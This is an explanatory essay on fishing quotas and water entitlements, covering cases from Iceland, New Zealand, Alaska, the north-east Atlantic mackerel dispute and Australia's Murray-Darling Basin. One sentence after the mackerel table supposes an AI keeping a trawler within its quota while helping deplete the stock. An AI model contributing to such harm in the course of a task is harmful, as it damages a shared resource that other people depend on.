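Now suppose the authority cuts the total by a fifth, to 8,000 tonnes. The owner with 1 per cent may land 80 tonnes. If the boat needs 100 tonnes to cover its costs, the owner can buy or rent quota for the other 20 from someone else, and the fleet still lands 8,000 tonnes.

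The cut may be a good investment for quota holders. If the stock recovers after three years and can sustain 12,000 tonnes a year, the owner with 1 per cent gives up 60 tonnes in total, then gains 20 tonnes a year. Ignoring interest, the owner breaks even after six years. In a race to fish, the owner could not count on getting any of the larger catch. As Tietenberg points out, polluters have no comparable reason to support a tighter cap, because the benefits of clean air go mostly to other people.

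But this incentive concerns the shared catch limit. An owner with a 1 per cent share who secretly lands an extra tonne keeps all the money and bears only 1 per cent of the damage to the stock, so quotas need enforcement as much as any other permit. Enforcement was weak in the Dutch cutter fisheries before 1988, and Tietenberg reports that the fleet kept growing and the race for fish continued despite individual quotas.

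The incentive is also weaker for fish that grow slowly. If a stock grows by 2 per cent a year and a bank pays 5 per cent, even a sole owner might profit by catching most of the fish now and investing the money.

### Iceland

Iceland introduced individual quotas for herring in the 1970s, after the stock collapsed, and for capelin in 1980. In 1984 it extended them to cod and other bottom-dwelling fish, allocating them mostly in proportion to each boat's catch over the previous three years. A 1990 law made the shares indefinite and freely transferable for most of the fleet.

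These shares did not rebuild the cod stock by themselves. Catches ran above scientific advice for years, and the number of spawning fish stayed low. In 2007 the government cut the cod limit by a third, from 193,000 to 130,000 tonnes, and later adopted a rule that ties the limit to a fifth of the stock. The index of spawning cod has been high for about 15 years, according to the national marine research institute's *Stofnmæling hrygningarþorsks með þorskanetum (SMN) 2026 framkvæmd og helstu niðurstöður* (Hafrannsóknastofnun, 2026). The timing suggests that the lower limit did more to rebuild the stock than the shares did, although owners with secure shares may have accepted the cut more readily.

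Iceland's long political dispute over quotas has been mainly about money. By law the fish stocks belong to the nation, and fishing companies pay a fee of 33 per cent of their profit from fishing. But most boats deliver to processing plants owned by the same company, and the companies recorded these sales at below-market prices. Suppose a kilo of cod costs 300 krónur to catch and would sell for 500 on the open market. If the company records a price of 400, it pays a fee of 33 krónur instead of 66.

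In July 2025 the Icelandic parliament voted to base its fishing fee on market prices, using Icelandic fish markets for cod and haddock and Norwegian prices for herring, blue whiting and mackerel. WeAreAquaculture's *Iceland passes new fishing fee law within a divided country* reports that the government expected the change to raise up to ISK 10 billion a year (about €70 million) on top of the ISK 10.2 billion companies already paid. The opposition kept the debate going for 160 hours, the longest in the parliament's history. The governing majority ended it by invoking a procedural rule known as the "nuclear option" (Iceland Monitor's *Fishing Fee Bill approved* (2025)), and the bill passed 34 to 23.

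The law, Alþingi's *Lög um breytingu á lögum um veiðigjald, nr. 145/2018* (2025), phases in the increase for the main species, with 85 per cent of the full fee in 2026 and 95 per cent in 2027. It also gives small companies 65 per cent off the first ISK 15 million of their yearly charge for cod and haddock and 45 per cent off the next 55 million. A company charged ISK 15 million therefore pays 5.25 million. According to the official gazette, the fee on a kilo of cod rose from ISK 26.66 in 2024 (Stjórnartíðindi's *Auglýsing um veiðigjald 2024* (2023)) to ISK 50.79 in 2026 (Stjórnartíðindi's *Auglýsing um veiðigjald 2026* (2025)).

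The industry association warned that companies would invest less and send more fish abroad unprocessed. In November 2026 an official of the governing Social Democratic Alliance replied that the three listed fishing companies had more than doubled their half-year profits since then (DV, *Þórður Snær segir að sagan hafi dæmt bábiljurnar um veiðigjöld*, 2026). But the chief executive of one of them, Brim, had said in October that fees had fallen in 2026 and that nobody dared to invest because the formula was so unpredictable (Gunnarsson, *Veiðigjöldin lækkað en ekki hækkað á þessu ári*, 2026).

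Profits are a poor test of either claim, because they also depend on the price of fish. In its results for 2025, Brim (2026) reported very high prices for cod, haddock and saithe, and attributed them mainly to poor catches in the Barents Sea. The fee probably has little effect on fish stocks, since the total allowable catch still determines how much the fleet may land.

### New Zealand

In 1986, New Zealand introduced quotas of fixed tonnages for most of its important commercial species. The government expected to buy some back when a stock declined and sell more when it grew. Scientists then sharply lowered their estimates for orange roughy, a deep-sea fish that can live for more than a century and recovers very slowly. Buying back enough quota would have been expensive, so in 1990 the government converted the tonnages into percentages of the total allowed catch. This gave holders more reason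 to resist a cut in that total, because they now bore its cost.

When the government first allocated quota, based on past commercial catches, it also ignored an older claim. In the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, the British Crown had guaranteed Māori possession of their fisheries. Māori groups went to court, and in 1987 a judge stopped the government from bringing more species into the system. Parliament transferred 10 per cent of existing quota to a Māori commission in 1989. Under a 1992 settlement, the government also paid NZ$150 million towards buying half of Sealord, a large fishing company, and promised Māori 20 per cent of the quota for any species it added later. In return, Māori gave up further claims to commercial fishing rights.

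A boat that tows a net cannot choose exactly what it catches. If a skipper has used up the boat's snapper quota and catches another tonne, New Zealand lets the skipper land it and pay a charge called the deemed value. Suppose snapper sells for $8 a kilo and renting quota costs $5 a kilo. If the charge is below $5, skippers will pay it instead of renting quota, and the fleet may exceed the limit. If it is above $8, they lose money by landing the fish and have a reason to dump it at sea. The charge therefore has to stay between the two prices, which both change during the season.

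In February 2025 the government proposed to let the fisheries minister approve several years of changes to a catch limit in one decision. This could let limits adjust more quickly to changes in a stock, but an early mistake could affect several seasons. The proposals would also have restricted public access to footage from cameras on boats.

### Alaska

By the early 1990s, halibut boats in the main Alaskan areas could fish only two or three days a year, usually one day at a time. In 1995 the federal government introduced individual quotas for halibut and sablefish, and the halibut season grew to about eight months. The fleets had often exceeded their limits before the change, and Tietenberg reports that they did so much less often afterwards. To keep quota with working fishermen, the rules cap how much anyone may hold and require most later buyers to be on board when the boat catches their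 fish.

Quotas for Bering Sea crab followed in 2005, according to Brinson and Thunberg (2016). The season for red king crab had sometimes lasted less than a week, and storms and icy decks made the fishery one of the most dangerous in the country. Vessel owners received nearly all the quota and captains about 3 per cent. Processing companies received rights to buy most of the catch, which protected their plants but limited where fishermen could sell.

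Individual quotas also cannot protect a stock from a marine heatwave. Alaska's snow crab fishery had individual quotas, but billions of crabs died after a heatwave in 2018 and 2019, probably from starvation. Alaska closed the fishery for the first time in 2022, setting the catch limit at zero, so quota holders could not catch any snow crab that season.

### Fewer collapses or steadier catches?

Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, give the most favourable evidence that quotas protect fish. They compiled catch records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, of which 121 had adopted individual transferable quotas or something similar by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10 per cent of its highest catch up to then. By 2003 about 27 per cent of the world's fisheries had collapsed on this definition,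 and collapse was about half as common in quota fisheries as in others.

Because governments might have introduced quotas mainly where fish were already doing well, the researchers matched quota fisheries with others in the same ecosystem, or with others for the same genus or species. The quota fisheries were still about 7 percentage points less likely to be collapsed. Each additional year under quotas lowered the risk by another 0.4 to 0.5 points, roughly cancelling the rise of 0.54 points a year elsewhere. The researchers estimated that if every fishery had switched to quotas in 1970, only 9 per cent would have been collapsed in 2003.

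The main weakness is that collapse is defined by catches, because no worldwide data on fish stocks existed. If a fishery that once landed 10,000 tonnes a year is limited to 900 so that the stock can recover, it counts as collapsed even if its fish are multiplying. A similar fishery that still lands 2,000 tonnes by working harder to find the last fish does not. Costello and colleagues argue that the measure exaggerates collapse and therefore makes their test conservative, and they got similar results with stricter thresholds. But if quotas make catches steadier, fewer quota fisheries will have a year below the threshold, even if they have no more fish on average.

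Quotas seem to make catches steadier. Essington (2010), in *Ecological indicators display reduced variation in North American catch share fisheries*, examined 15 programmes using data on stocks as well as catches. Where possible, he compared a fishery before and after it adopted quotas with a similar fishery that had not adopted them. Year-to-year variation in landings fell by 62 per cent on average, and catches stayed closer to their limits, but the average size of the stocks hardly changed.

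Part of the reason is that many stocks did not need rebuilding. Of eight fisheries with explicit targets, five had more fish than the target before quotas began. On average, stocks fell from 23 per cent above target to 3 per cent above. Three of the eight were catching fish faster than their targets allowed before quotas, and none were afterwards.

Essington's data on sablefish show that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead about the effect of quotas. After Alaska introduced quotas, its catch fell from about 130 per cent of the limit to 100 per cent. But the catch in the rest of the American Pacific fishery, which had no individual quotas at the time, fell even more relative to its limit.

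### Separating the shares from the limit

Governments often set a stricter catch limit and count landings more carefully when they introduce individual quotas, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the quotas. Melnychuk, Essington and colleagues (2012) therefore separated the effect of a fleet-wide limit from the additional effect of individual quotas. They found that individual quotas kept catches closer to the limit, but found no evidence that either measure increased the amount of fish. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives for Western North American Groundfish Fisheries* similarly reports that stocks with a fleet-wide limit and no individual quotas generally stayed within their targets.

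Comparing only fisheries with equally strict catch limits can understate the benefit of individual quotas, because the quotas may themselves lead to stricter limits. Dutch plaice fishermen, for example, accepted a gradual halving of their total catch under individual quotas, and higher prices partly offset the loss.

Quotas also work poorly when the limit is wrong or people ignore it. Tietenberg cites a review of 37 fisheries with individual quotas. In 24 of them, stocks declined at least temporarily after the quotas began. The review attributed the declines mainly to poor information about the fish and illegal fishing. Twenty of the 24 also had conventional rules, such as closed areas and limits on vessels, which did not prevent the declines either.

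The evidence that quotas slow the race to fish is stronger. *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) matched each of 39 American quota fisheries with a similar fishery that did not change at the same time. Birkenbach explains in *Research highlight* that, on average, the quota fisheries took about a month longer to land 80 per cent of the year's catch. A few seasons became shorter, mostly for cheap species in fisheries where boats catch several species. Crews may have caught the cheap fish quickly to leave more time for the valuable ones.

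These studies suggest that individual quotas mainly help a fleet keep to its catch limit. They increase the number of fish only if that limit is low enough. The strongest argument for an indirect benefit to fish is that quota holders become more willing to accept a low limit.

### Who gains and who loses?

In the example of the 100 boats, each boat needed only 10 days to catch its 100 tonnes, so 10 boats could catch all 10,000 tonnes in a 100-day season. Owners can save a lot of money by selling their quota to one another and scrapping the other 90 boats. Scrapping the boats makes fishing more efficient but also eliminates most of the jobs. If each boat has a crew of five, 50 people working 100 days each would replace 500 people working 10 days each.

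The Bering Sea red king crab fleet similarly shrank from about 250 boats to 89 in the first quota season. The economists Joshua Abbott, Brian Garber-Yonts and James Wilen found in 2010 that the number of people working on crab boats fell roughly in line with the number of boats, while total hours spent fishing stayed about the same. Many who kept their jobs earned considerably more per season and per day. But they earned less per pound landed, partly because boats now had to pay for quota.

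The first recipients gain most, since they get a valuable right free. An opinion article, Vísir's *Fær þjóðin eðlilega rentu?*, cites a 2020 study of Iceland's resource rent, which is the profit left after all normal costs, including a normal return on capital. The rent averaged about $380 million a year from 2008 to 2017. Roughly 20 per cent went to the public, 40 per cent to people who had sold their quota and 40 per cent to companies still fishing. According to the article, when the Faroe Islands auctioned one-year mackerel quotas from 2016 to 2019, buyers paid 46 to 78 per cent of the average value of the landed fish. The Faroes went back to quotas and a fee in 2020.

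Later entrants have to buy or rent quota. If fish sells for €5 a kilo and quota rents for €3, the skipper has €2 left to pay for fuel, the boat and the crew. The person collecting the €3 need not own a boat. In Iceland, two fishermen who objected to paying for quota took their case to the UN Human Rights Committee. Renting also weakens the incentive to conserve, because a skipper who rents for one season gains nothing from having more fish in ten years.

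Higher fees can be hard on later entrants too. Suppose the right to land a kilo of cod each year is worth ISK 200 a year, and the government then adds an annual fee of ISK 50, which cuts the right's value to its holder to ISK 150 a year. A first recipient who kept the quota loses part of what they got for free, but someone who bought it last year paid a price based on the full ISK 200 a year, and the seller keeps all of that money.

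When an owner sells quota to a company in another town, the local processing plant and harbour lose business although they had no part in the sale. Iceland tries to limit this by reserving some fish as community quota. For example, boats using the quota of the small town of Blönduós must land their catch there or in nearby Skagaströnd, under the rules in Stjórnartíðindi's *Auglýsing um (2.) staðfestingu reglna sveitarfélaga um úthlutun byggðakvóta til fiskiskipa* (2026). Such rules keep work in small towns but can prevent a boat from landing its fish where processing is cheapest.

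Governments can also help small boats by allowing a larger catch. In 2026 Iceland gave them 2,700 tonnes of cod beyond what it had already allocated for the season. The regulation, Stjórnartíðindi's *Reglugerð um (9.) breytingu á reglugerð nr. 860/2025 um leyfilegan heildarafla* (2026), requires the government to deduct the extra fish from later allocations by the 2029/30 season, which will leave less to allocate in the meantime.

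## What happens when more is handed out than nature supplies?

A government can divide a catch limit fairly, check every landing and still lose the fish if the limit is too high. Governments have also often granted lasting rights to more water than a river can supply. Regulators can correct a catch limit the following year, provided the countries that share the stock agree. Water rights are much harder to take back once people have bought them, borrowed against them and built farms that depend on them. Australia has been taking them back in one river basin for three decades and has committed about A$13 billion to the effort.

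### From a stock estimate to catch advice

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, estimates how many mackerel there are in the north-east Atlantic. Its scientists combine the ages of landed fish, a survey of mackerel eggs every three years, a yearly trawl survey and the recapture of tagged fish. A statistical model then finds the number of fish of each age that best fits this evidence.

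If *N* fish are alive at the start of a year, *M* is the rate at which they die naturally and *F* is the rate at which fishing kills them, the number caught is

*C* = *N* × *F*/(*F* + *M*) × (1 − e^−(*F* + *M*)).

ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025) gives 0.191 as the highest fishing mortality rate (*F*) that the stock can safely sustain in the long run, and forecasts a rate of 0.29 for 2025. With 1,000 fish and a natural mortality rate (*M*) of 0.15, for example, the first rate gives a catch of 162 fish and the second gives 235.

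ICES also compares the weight of spawning fish with two lines. Below the critical limit of 3.07 million tonnes, the stock may no longer produce enough young. The trigger, at 4.12 million tonnes, adds a margin for errors in the estimate. If the spawning stock *S* is above the trigger, ICES advises fishing at 0.191. If it is below, the ordinary rule reduces the rate in proportion:

*F* = 0.191 × *S*/4.12.

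In 2025 the spawning stock was about 2.74 million tonnes, so the rule gave a rate of 0.127 and a catch of 299,010 tonnes for 2026. But the stock was below the critical limit, and in that case ICES advises a catch low enough to give the stock at least an even chance of being back above the limit after a year of fishing. That lowered the advised catch to 174,357 tonnes, 70 per cent less than the year before.

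| Catch in 2026 | Reason for the figure | Forecast spawning stock in 2027 | Chance of being below the critical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No fishing | 3.22 million tonnes | 39% |
| 174,357 tonnes | ICES's advice | 3.07 million tonnes | 50% |
| 299,010 tonnes | Ordinary rule | 2.96 million tonnes | 57% |
| 435,390 tonnes | Full rate of 0.191 | 2.85 million tonnes | 65% |
| 755,143 tonnes | Same catch as in 2025 | 2.59 million tonnes | 79% |

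Biologists can estimate these risks, but somebody has to decide which risk is acceptable. The forecasts are also uncertain. Fish aged two and three made up more than 40 per cent of the spawning stock forecast for 2027, and ICES had to assume how many of them there would be. Ian Gatt, who represents Scottish mackerel fishermen, complained in *Scottish mackerel fishermen slam catch advice for 2026* (Fish Focus, 2025) of "bad assumptions and frankly guesswork".

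### How ministers raise a limit

In the EU, the Commission proposes catch limits after receiving ICES's advice, and the member countries' fisheries ministers decide. Each country gets a fixed percentage of each stock's limit, so a minister whose country gets 20 per cent can secure another 100 tonnes for its fleet only if the whole limit rises by 500. The other ministers have little reason to object, since their fleets share the remaining 400. The ministers also set limits for many stocks at one meeting, which lets them trade support.

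EU catch limits averaged 20 per cent above scientific advice between 2001 and 2015, according to Carpenter's *Landing the blame*, which examines how much each country influenced the limits. For 2016, LSE's *Progress on overfishing is at risk* (2016) ranks Ireland and Spain highest, with quotas 26 and 24 per cent above advice. EU law required sustainable fishing of every stock by 2015 where possible and by 2020 at the latest, yet the number of stocks with sustainable limits did not rise between 2015 and 2016. The New Economics Foundation, the think tank that kept this yearly count, ended it with *Landing the blame* (2020).

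This kind of bargaining continues. In October 2026, ministers set catch limits for the Baltic Sea, where boats may land western herring and both cod stocks only as unavoidable by-catch, with an exception for small boats fishing western herring. The Commission wanted to cut the by-catch limits by 88 per cent for western cod, 51 per cent for eastern cod and 45 per cent for western herring. 24Kurier's *Państwa UE uzgodniły kwoty połowowe na Bałtyku na 2027 r* (2026) reports that ministers kept all three unchanged. The western cod limit therefore stays at 266 tonnes instead of falling to about 32. Ministers have a practical reason to resist such cuts, because a very small by-catch limit can stop boats from fishing for healthier species that swim with the cod.

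A limit can exceed the Commission's proposal and still be within the scientific advice. Ministers also raised the limit for central Baltic herring by 71 per cent, although the Commission had proposed 49 per cent. The Council maintains that the higher figure is below what scientists recommended, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict*.

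### Mackerel: a total without shares

Mackerel swim through the waters of several countries, and no authority can divide the catch among them. The governments often agree on a total catch but not on how to share it, so each announces its own quota. The Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks* records that in October 2024 the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total of 576,958 tonnes for 2025. ICES had advised the same total, but the quotas for 2025 added up to 760,714 tonnes.

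The dispute grew after mackerel spread north and west in the 2000s. Iceland caught 363 tonnes in 2005 and 112,286 tonnes in 2008. It claimed a share because the fish now fed in its waters, while countries that had fished mackerel for decades based their claims on past catches. A country that cuts its own quota leaves fish for its rivals, and it may also weaken its claim, because recent catches influence later bargaining. This incentive to keep catches high resembles the one that grandfathering creates, but it has lasted for well over a decade.

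| Year | ICES's advice | Sum of declared quotas | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 927,000–1,011,000 tonnes | 1,392,000 | 1,402,000 |
| 2018 | 551,000 | 998,000 | 1,024,000 |
| 2022 | 795,000 | 1,188,000 | 1,047,000 |
| 2024 | 739,000 | 991,000 | 898,000 |
| 2025 | 577,000 | 761,000 | 755,000 (expected) |
| 2026 | 174,000 | At least 305,000 | About 400,000 (expected) |

Since 2010, catches have exceeded the advised level by 39 per cent on average, even though skippers mostly stayed within their national quotas. An AI told to keep a Faroese trawler within its quota could have done so while helping to deplete the stock.

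Norwegian scientists quoted by FiskerForum attribute the decline between 2013 and 2022 mainly to weak recruitment, meaning fewer young fish joined the stock. Excessive catches were therefore probably not the main cause. But a stock that replaces itself slowly can support less fishing, so catches above the advised level do more harm.

On 15 December 2025, the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands reached a deal without the EU, Greenland or Russia. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets the 2026 total at 299,010 tonnes, the figure given by ICES's ordinary rule. After transfers among the four, the UK gets 30.55 per cent, Norway 26.40, the Faroes 12.00 and Iceland 10.50. The shares apply until the end of 2028 and continue after that unless a party withdraws or the four change them.

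The four shares add up to 79.45 per cent, or about 237,600 tonnes, which exceeds ICES's advice by more than a third. Russia then set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, or 22.5 per cent of the total, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). So the five countries had claimed about 102 per cent of the total before the EU or Greenland received anything. Each of the four may also exceed its quota by up to 10 per cent and have the excess deducted from its quota the next year. In the same document, the four asked ICES to test a long-term plan that would suspend such borrowing whenever the stock is below the trigger. The stock was below the trigger when they signed.

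The EU fishing industry objected that the deal rewarded countries for setting inflated quotas, as Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing* reports. The EU based its provisional limit for the first half of 2026 on 90 per cent of ICES's advice. Further talks on shares made no progress in March 2026, according to the European Commission (2026).

In June 2026, the four countries and Greenland told ICES that they wanted some fishing to continue even if the stock was below safe limits, to balance its recovery against social and economic needs. In their request, ICES's *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules (HCRs)* (2026), they asked what effects different rules for a partial recovery would have.

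The stock was in better condition than ICES had forecast. In September 2026, ICES estimated the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes, just above the critical limit, and doubled its advised catch to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. In Strong's *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (2026), Gatt said this vindicated the countries that set the 2026 total. But the expected catch was about 400,000 tonnes, a third above even that total. Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, attributes the improvement in *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026) to the halving of the catch since 2025 and a reasonable number of two-year-old fish joining the spawning stock. It also warns of a 33 per cent risk that the stock will fall below the limit in 2028 even if everyone follows the advice.

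The doubling also overstates the recovery, because the stricter rule stopped applying once the stock crossed the critical limit. The new figure is only 18 per cent above the 299,010 tonnes that the ordinary rule gave for 2026.

In October, the six governments agreed on ICES's figure for 2027 but again failed to agree on shares, the Russian trade outlet Fishnews reports. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which regulates fishing in international waters, adopted the same total in November. It set aside 1,765 tonnes for Russia, half a per cent of the total, with sanctions if Russia catches more. Russia voted against, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*. A similar limit of 1,495 tonnes had applied since August 2026, and the EU had been turning away boats that carried Russian mackerel caught above it. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, closing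 ports means outsiders lose customers if they ignore the limit, but it does not settle how much the other six may catch.

### Too many licences on the Murray and the Darling

The Murray-Darling Basin covers about a million square kilometres of south-eastern Australia, a seventh of the country. For most of the twentieth century, its state governments wanted irrigation to spread, so they built dams and issued water licences freely. Each licence was tied to a piece of land. Many holders used only part of their water or none, which helped hide how much the states had promised.

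In 1991, toxic algae covered about 1,000 kilometres of the Darling River. An official audit in 1995 found that the volume of water taken from the rivers had grown by about 8 per cent in six years, and that the median flow reaching the sea was only 21 per cent of its natural level. Users were taking only about two thirds of what their licences allowed, so they could take considerably more without new licences.

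The governments responded with a cap, provisional from 1995 and permanent from 1997. It limited each state's annual water use to what users would have taken in that year's weather with the dams, pumps, farms and rules of 1993–94. The cap stopped growth in water use, but it was based on recent use rather than on how much water the rivers needed, and it left the licences in place.

At the same time, the states were separating water from land so that farmers could sell one without the other. They agreed on this reform in 1994 and extended it in a national agreement in 2004. A farmer could now hold a water entitlement, a lasting right to a share of a water source. Each year the state credits the entitlement with an allocation, the volume its holder may use that year. An entitlement of 100 megalitres (a megalitre is a million litres) with an allocation of 60 per cent provides 60 megalitres. The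 farmer can sell the entitlement and the allocation separately.

Entitlements also differ in reliability. Suppose a river has high-reliability entitlements for 300 units and low-reliability entitlements for 700. If 650 units are available, high-reliability holders receive all 300 of theirs, and low-reliability holders share the remaining 350, half their nominal volume. If only 300 are available, low-reliability holders get nothing. Orchard owners tend to want high reliability because their trees die without water. Rice growers can plant less in a dry year, so cheaper, low-reliability water may suit them better. Entitlements can therefore add up to more than the supply in a dry year without being a mistake, as long as they don't let users take more over the years than the river can lose without lasting damage.

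### Dormant licences wake up

Trade made the unused licences valuable. Suppose a state has issued 100 licences of 10 units each, and the river can supply 700 units. Only 60 holders use their licences, so they take 600 units and there is no shortage. If the state then allows trade, the other 40 holders, who have no use for the water themselves, can sell it to someone who does. If all 40 sell, claims reach 1,000 units, 300 more than the river can supply.

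If the state reduces every allocation to 70 per cent, each licence yields 7 units. The 60 existing users need another 180 units to continue as before, and the 40 dormant holders have 280 to sell. The existing users must now pay for water they used to receive with their licences. New users can buy the remaining 100 units, which previously stayed in the river.

Australians call licences that nobody uses sleepers and licences that holders use only partly dozers. After the cap began, trade brought many of them into use, and states had to hold down allocations to existing users to stay within the cap. The trades were still useful, since they moved water to farmers who valued it more. But part of the new sellers' gain came from irrigators who had changed nothing and now had a less reliable supply.

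### The Basin Plan and its target

A severe drought from the late 1990s to 2009 made the problem hard to ignore. Under the Water Act of 2007, the federal government created a Basin authority to set limits reflecting an "environmentally sustainable level of take".

In 2010 the authority estimated in a published guide that the environment needed between 3,000 and 7,600 more gigalitres a year on average (a gigalitre is 1,000 megalitres). Irrigators burned copies of the guide in Griffith. The Basin Plan of November 2012 settled on 2,750 gigalitres, reducing the limit on surface water use from 13,623 gigalitres to 10,873. A South Australian royal commission concluded in 2019 that the authority had acted unlawfully by letting economic and social considerations lower the environmental figure. The federal government rejected this reading of the Act.

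The target later fell to 2,075 gigalitres. The authority's 2018 amendments cut 605 gigalitres from it to account for engineering projects that were supposed to achieve the same environmental results with less water, for example by using gates to flood a wetland when the river is not high. Another 70 gigalitres came off after a review of the effects on northern towns. Under a separate part of the plan, a further 450 gigalitres was to be recovered, at first only through projects that did not harm communities.

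The government recovers water by buying entitlements from willing sellers or by subsidising more efficient irrigation in return for part of the water saved. A public body, the Commonwealth Environmental Water Holder, then owns the entitlements and uses their allocations for rivers and wetlands. Purchases were unpopular in irrigation districts, and in 2015 Parliament limited them to 1,500 gigalitres.

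By late 2023, governments had delivered less than a tenth of the additional 450 gigalitres. Parliament then removed the limit on water purchases, let them count towards the 450 gigalitres and extended the deadline for delivering it to the end of 2027. It gave the engineering projects until the end of 2026. Victoria refused to sign the new agreement because it opposed further purchases.

### Does a litre saved reach the river?

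The economists Quentin Grafton and Sarah Wheeler concluded in a 2018 review that water from subsidised works cost more than twice as much per litre as purchased water. If purchases cost A$2,000 a megalitre and works A$5,000, A$1 billion recovers 500 gigalitres through purchases or 200 through works. Supporters of works reply that the money also modernises farms and keeps production in the district. They have a point, but that makes the subsidy partly industrial policy, so counting all of it as the price of environmental water is misleading.

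A more serious objection is that some of the water counted as saved was already returning to the river. Suppose a farm takes 100 units from the river. Its crops use 70, and the other 30 seep back. New pipes let it grow the same crops with 80 units, of which 10 seep back. The farm saves 20 units, gives the government an entitlement to 10 and keeps the other 10 to expand.

| | Taken from the river | Seeps back | Net loss to the river |
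|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| After the works | 90 | 11 | 79 |
| If the government buys 10 units instead | 90 | 27 | 63 |

The official accounts credit the river with 10 units in both cases, but it actually loses 9 from the works and gains 7 from the purchase. Even if the farm handed over all 20 units it saved, the river's net gain would be zero.

The actual saving depends on where the seepage used to go. If it evaporated or entered salty groundwater, stopping it saves water. John Williams and Grafton argued in 2019 that lost return flows could cancel much of the claimed recovery, while a University of Melbourne team working for the Basin authority had estimated a much smaller loss. Wheeler and colleagues found in 2020 that irrigators who received subsidies increased their water use by 21 to 28 per cent compared with those who did not. This suggests farms expand, although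 farmers who planned to expand may also have been more likely to apply.

### Are the rivers healthier?

Environmental water has helped particular places. Managers have used it to flood wetlands for breeding waterbirds, prompt fish to spawn and carry salt out through the mouth of the Murray. The Basin authority found in its 2020 evaluation that conditions would have been worse without the plan.

Evidence for the Basin as a whole is weaker. The Wentworth Group, an association of environmental scientists, compared measured flows from 2012 to 2019 with what the plan should have produced given the actual weather, and found about 20 per cent less water than expected. The authority disputed the comparison and put more weight on the exceptionally dry conditions. Unmeasured or illegal pumping or errors in the models could explain part of such a gap.

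Mass fish deaths near Menindee, on the lower Darling, show how hard it is to assign blame. A million or more fish may have died in the summer of 2018–19. The Australian Academy of Science mainly blamed a lack of water after years of excessive extraction, while a government panel gave more weight to drought and to sudden weather changes that mixed oxygen-poor water through the river. In March 2023, tens of millions died at the same place after floods, when fish were abundant and oxygen was low. More environmental water might have prevented the 2018–19 deaths, but it is less clear that it would have prevented those in 2023.

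### What happens to the towns?

As with fishing quota, a sale of water can take business from local firms that had no part in it. It can also raise costs for neighbouring farms. If 100 farms equally share a channel that costs A$1 million a year to run, each pays A$10,000. If 30 sell their water and leave, the other 70 pay about A$14,300 each. Australian rules let the channel's operator charge departing farms a fee, which covers some of this cost.

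The Basin authority's 2016 review of the northern rivers found large job losses in a few small towns that depended on irrigation, such as Dirranbandi and Collarenebri. These findings were the main reason for the 70-gigalitre reduction. Towns with more varied economies suffered less.

Estimates of losses across the whole Basin vary widely. Wheeler's reviews of the research find that weaker studies, many of them by consultants, tend to report larger losses than better ones. Simply comparing a town before and after purchases also picks up the effects of drought, mechanisation and the long-term movement of people to larger centres. Surveys of sellers found that most had sold only part of their water and kept farming, and many used the money to pay off debts.

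The average effect may well be small, but it is larger in Dirranbandi. The government can buy water wherever it is cheapest, or it can pay more to spread its purchases and protect vulnerable towns. It has also set aside money for affected communities, though a grant for new businesses may not help someone who has already lost a job at a cotton gin.

### Cutting, buying or cancelling

In the example of 100 licences, the state has to bring claims of 1,000 units down to 700. Suppose a licence sells for A$20,000.

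| Remedy | Existing user | Dormant holder | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut every licence by 30 per cent | Gets 7 units instead of 10 | Can use or sell 7 units | None |
| Buy 30 licences | Keeps 10 units or sells the licence | Keeps 10 units or sells the licence | A$600,000 |
| Cancel 30 of the 40 dormant licences | Keeps 10 units | 30 holders get nothing | None, unless the law requires compensation |

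A proportional cut is quick and treats every licence alike. It also adjusts automatically if the river shrinks again. But it falls hardest on existing users, who had planned around 10 units, while holders of dormant licences keep an asset that was worth nothing before trade. Every holder also loses something, which unites them against the cut, and a government that expects their opposition may set the limit too high.

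Purchases avoid most of that opposition. People who value their water least tend to sell first, which keeps the loss of production small. But many of these sellers may hold dormant licences. If the state spends A$600,000 on 30 dormant licences, use stays at 600 units and no more water is left in the river. The purchase does limit future use, because holders of the other 70 licences can never claim more than 700 units. The price also rises as the state buys, and if the supply later falls to 560 units, the state has to buy again or make cuts. The EU's reserve, by contrast, withdraws surplus carbon allowances by formula, without paying anyone.

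Cancelling dormant licences has the appeal of taking water that nobody was using, but advance notice encourages extra use, as it does before grandfathering. If 20 of the 40 holders start pumping, use rises from 600 to 800 units before the state has cancelled anything. Cancellation also penalises people who deliberately left water in the river or kept a licence as insurance against drought.

New South Wales combined these remedies for groundwater in the 2000s. It cut entitlements sharply in six over-allocated groundwater systems, giving more weight to holders who had used their water. The state, the federal government and irrigators shared the cost of payments to those who lost out. This protected existing farms better than an equal cut would have, but it also rewarded the heaviest past users.

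A drier climate could require lower limits on water use. In 2008, Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, found that the rules for sharing water would protect irrigators from much of the expected decline in water and leave the environment to bear a disproportionate share. Much environmental water is not covered by an entitlement and is whatever remains after users take their allocations. The law requires the Basin authority to review the plan in 2026, including the risks from climate change. If it recommends lower limits, governments will again have to choose between paying entitlement holders and cutting their entitlements.

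## Is a permit property or a revocable permission?

A government that has issued too many permits can buy some back or cut them, and the choice depends partly on whether a permit is property or a revocable permission. The government usually has to pay to take property, but it can withdraw a permission without compensation. Taking someone's property also crosses a boundary in a way that withdrawing one's own permission may not.

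Ownership combines several powers. The owner of a house can use it, keep other people out, sell it and demand payment if the state takes it to build a road. A tenant can use the house and keep strangers out, but usually can't sell it. Tradable permits nearly always include the powers to use, exclude and sell in some form, so most disputes are about whether the state must pay permit holders if it takes their permits away.

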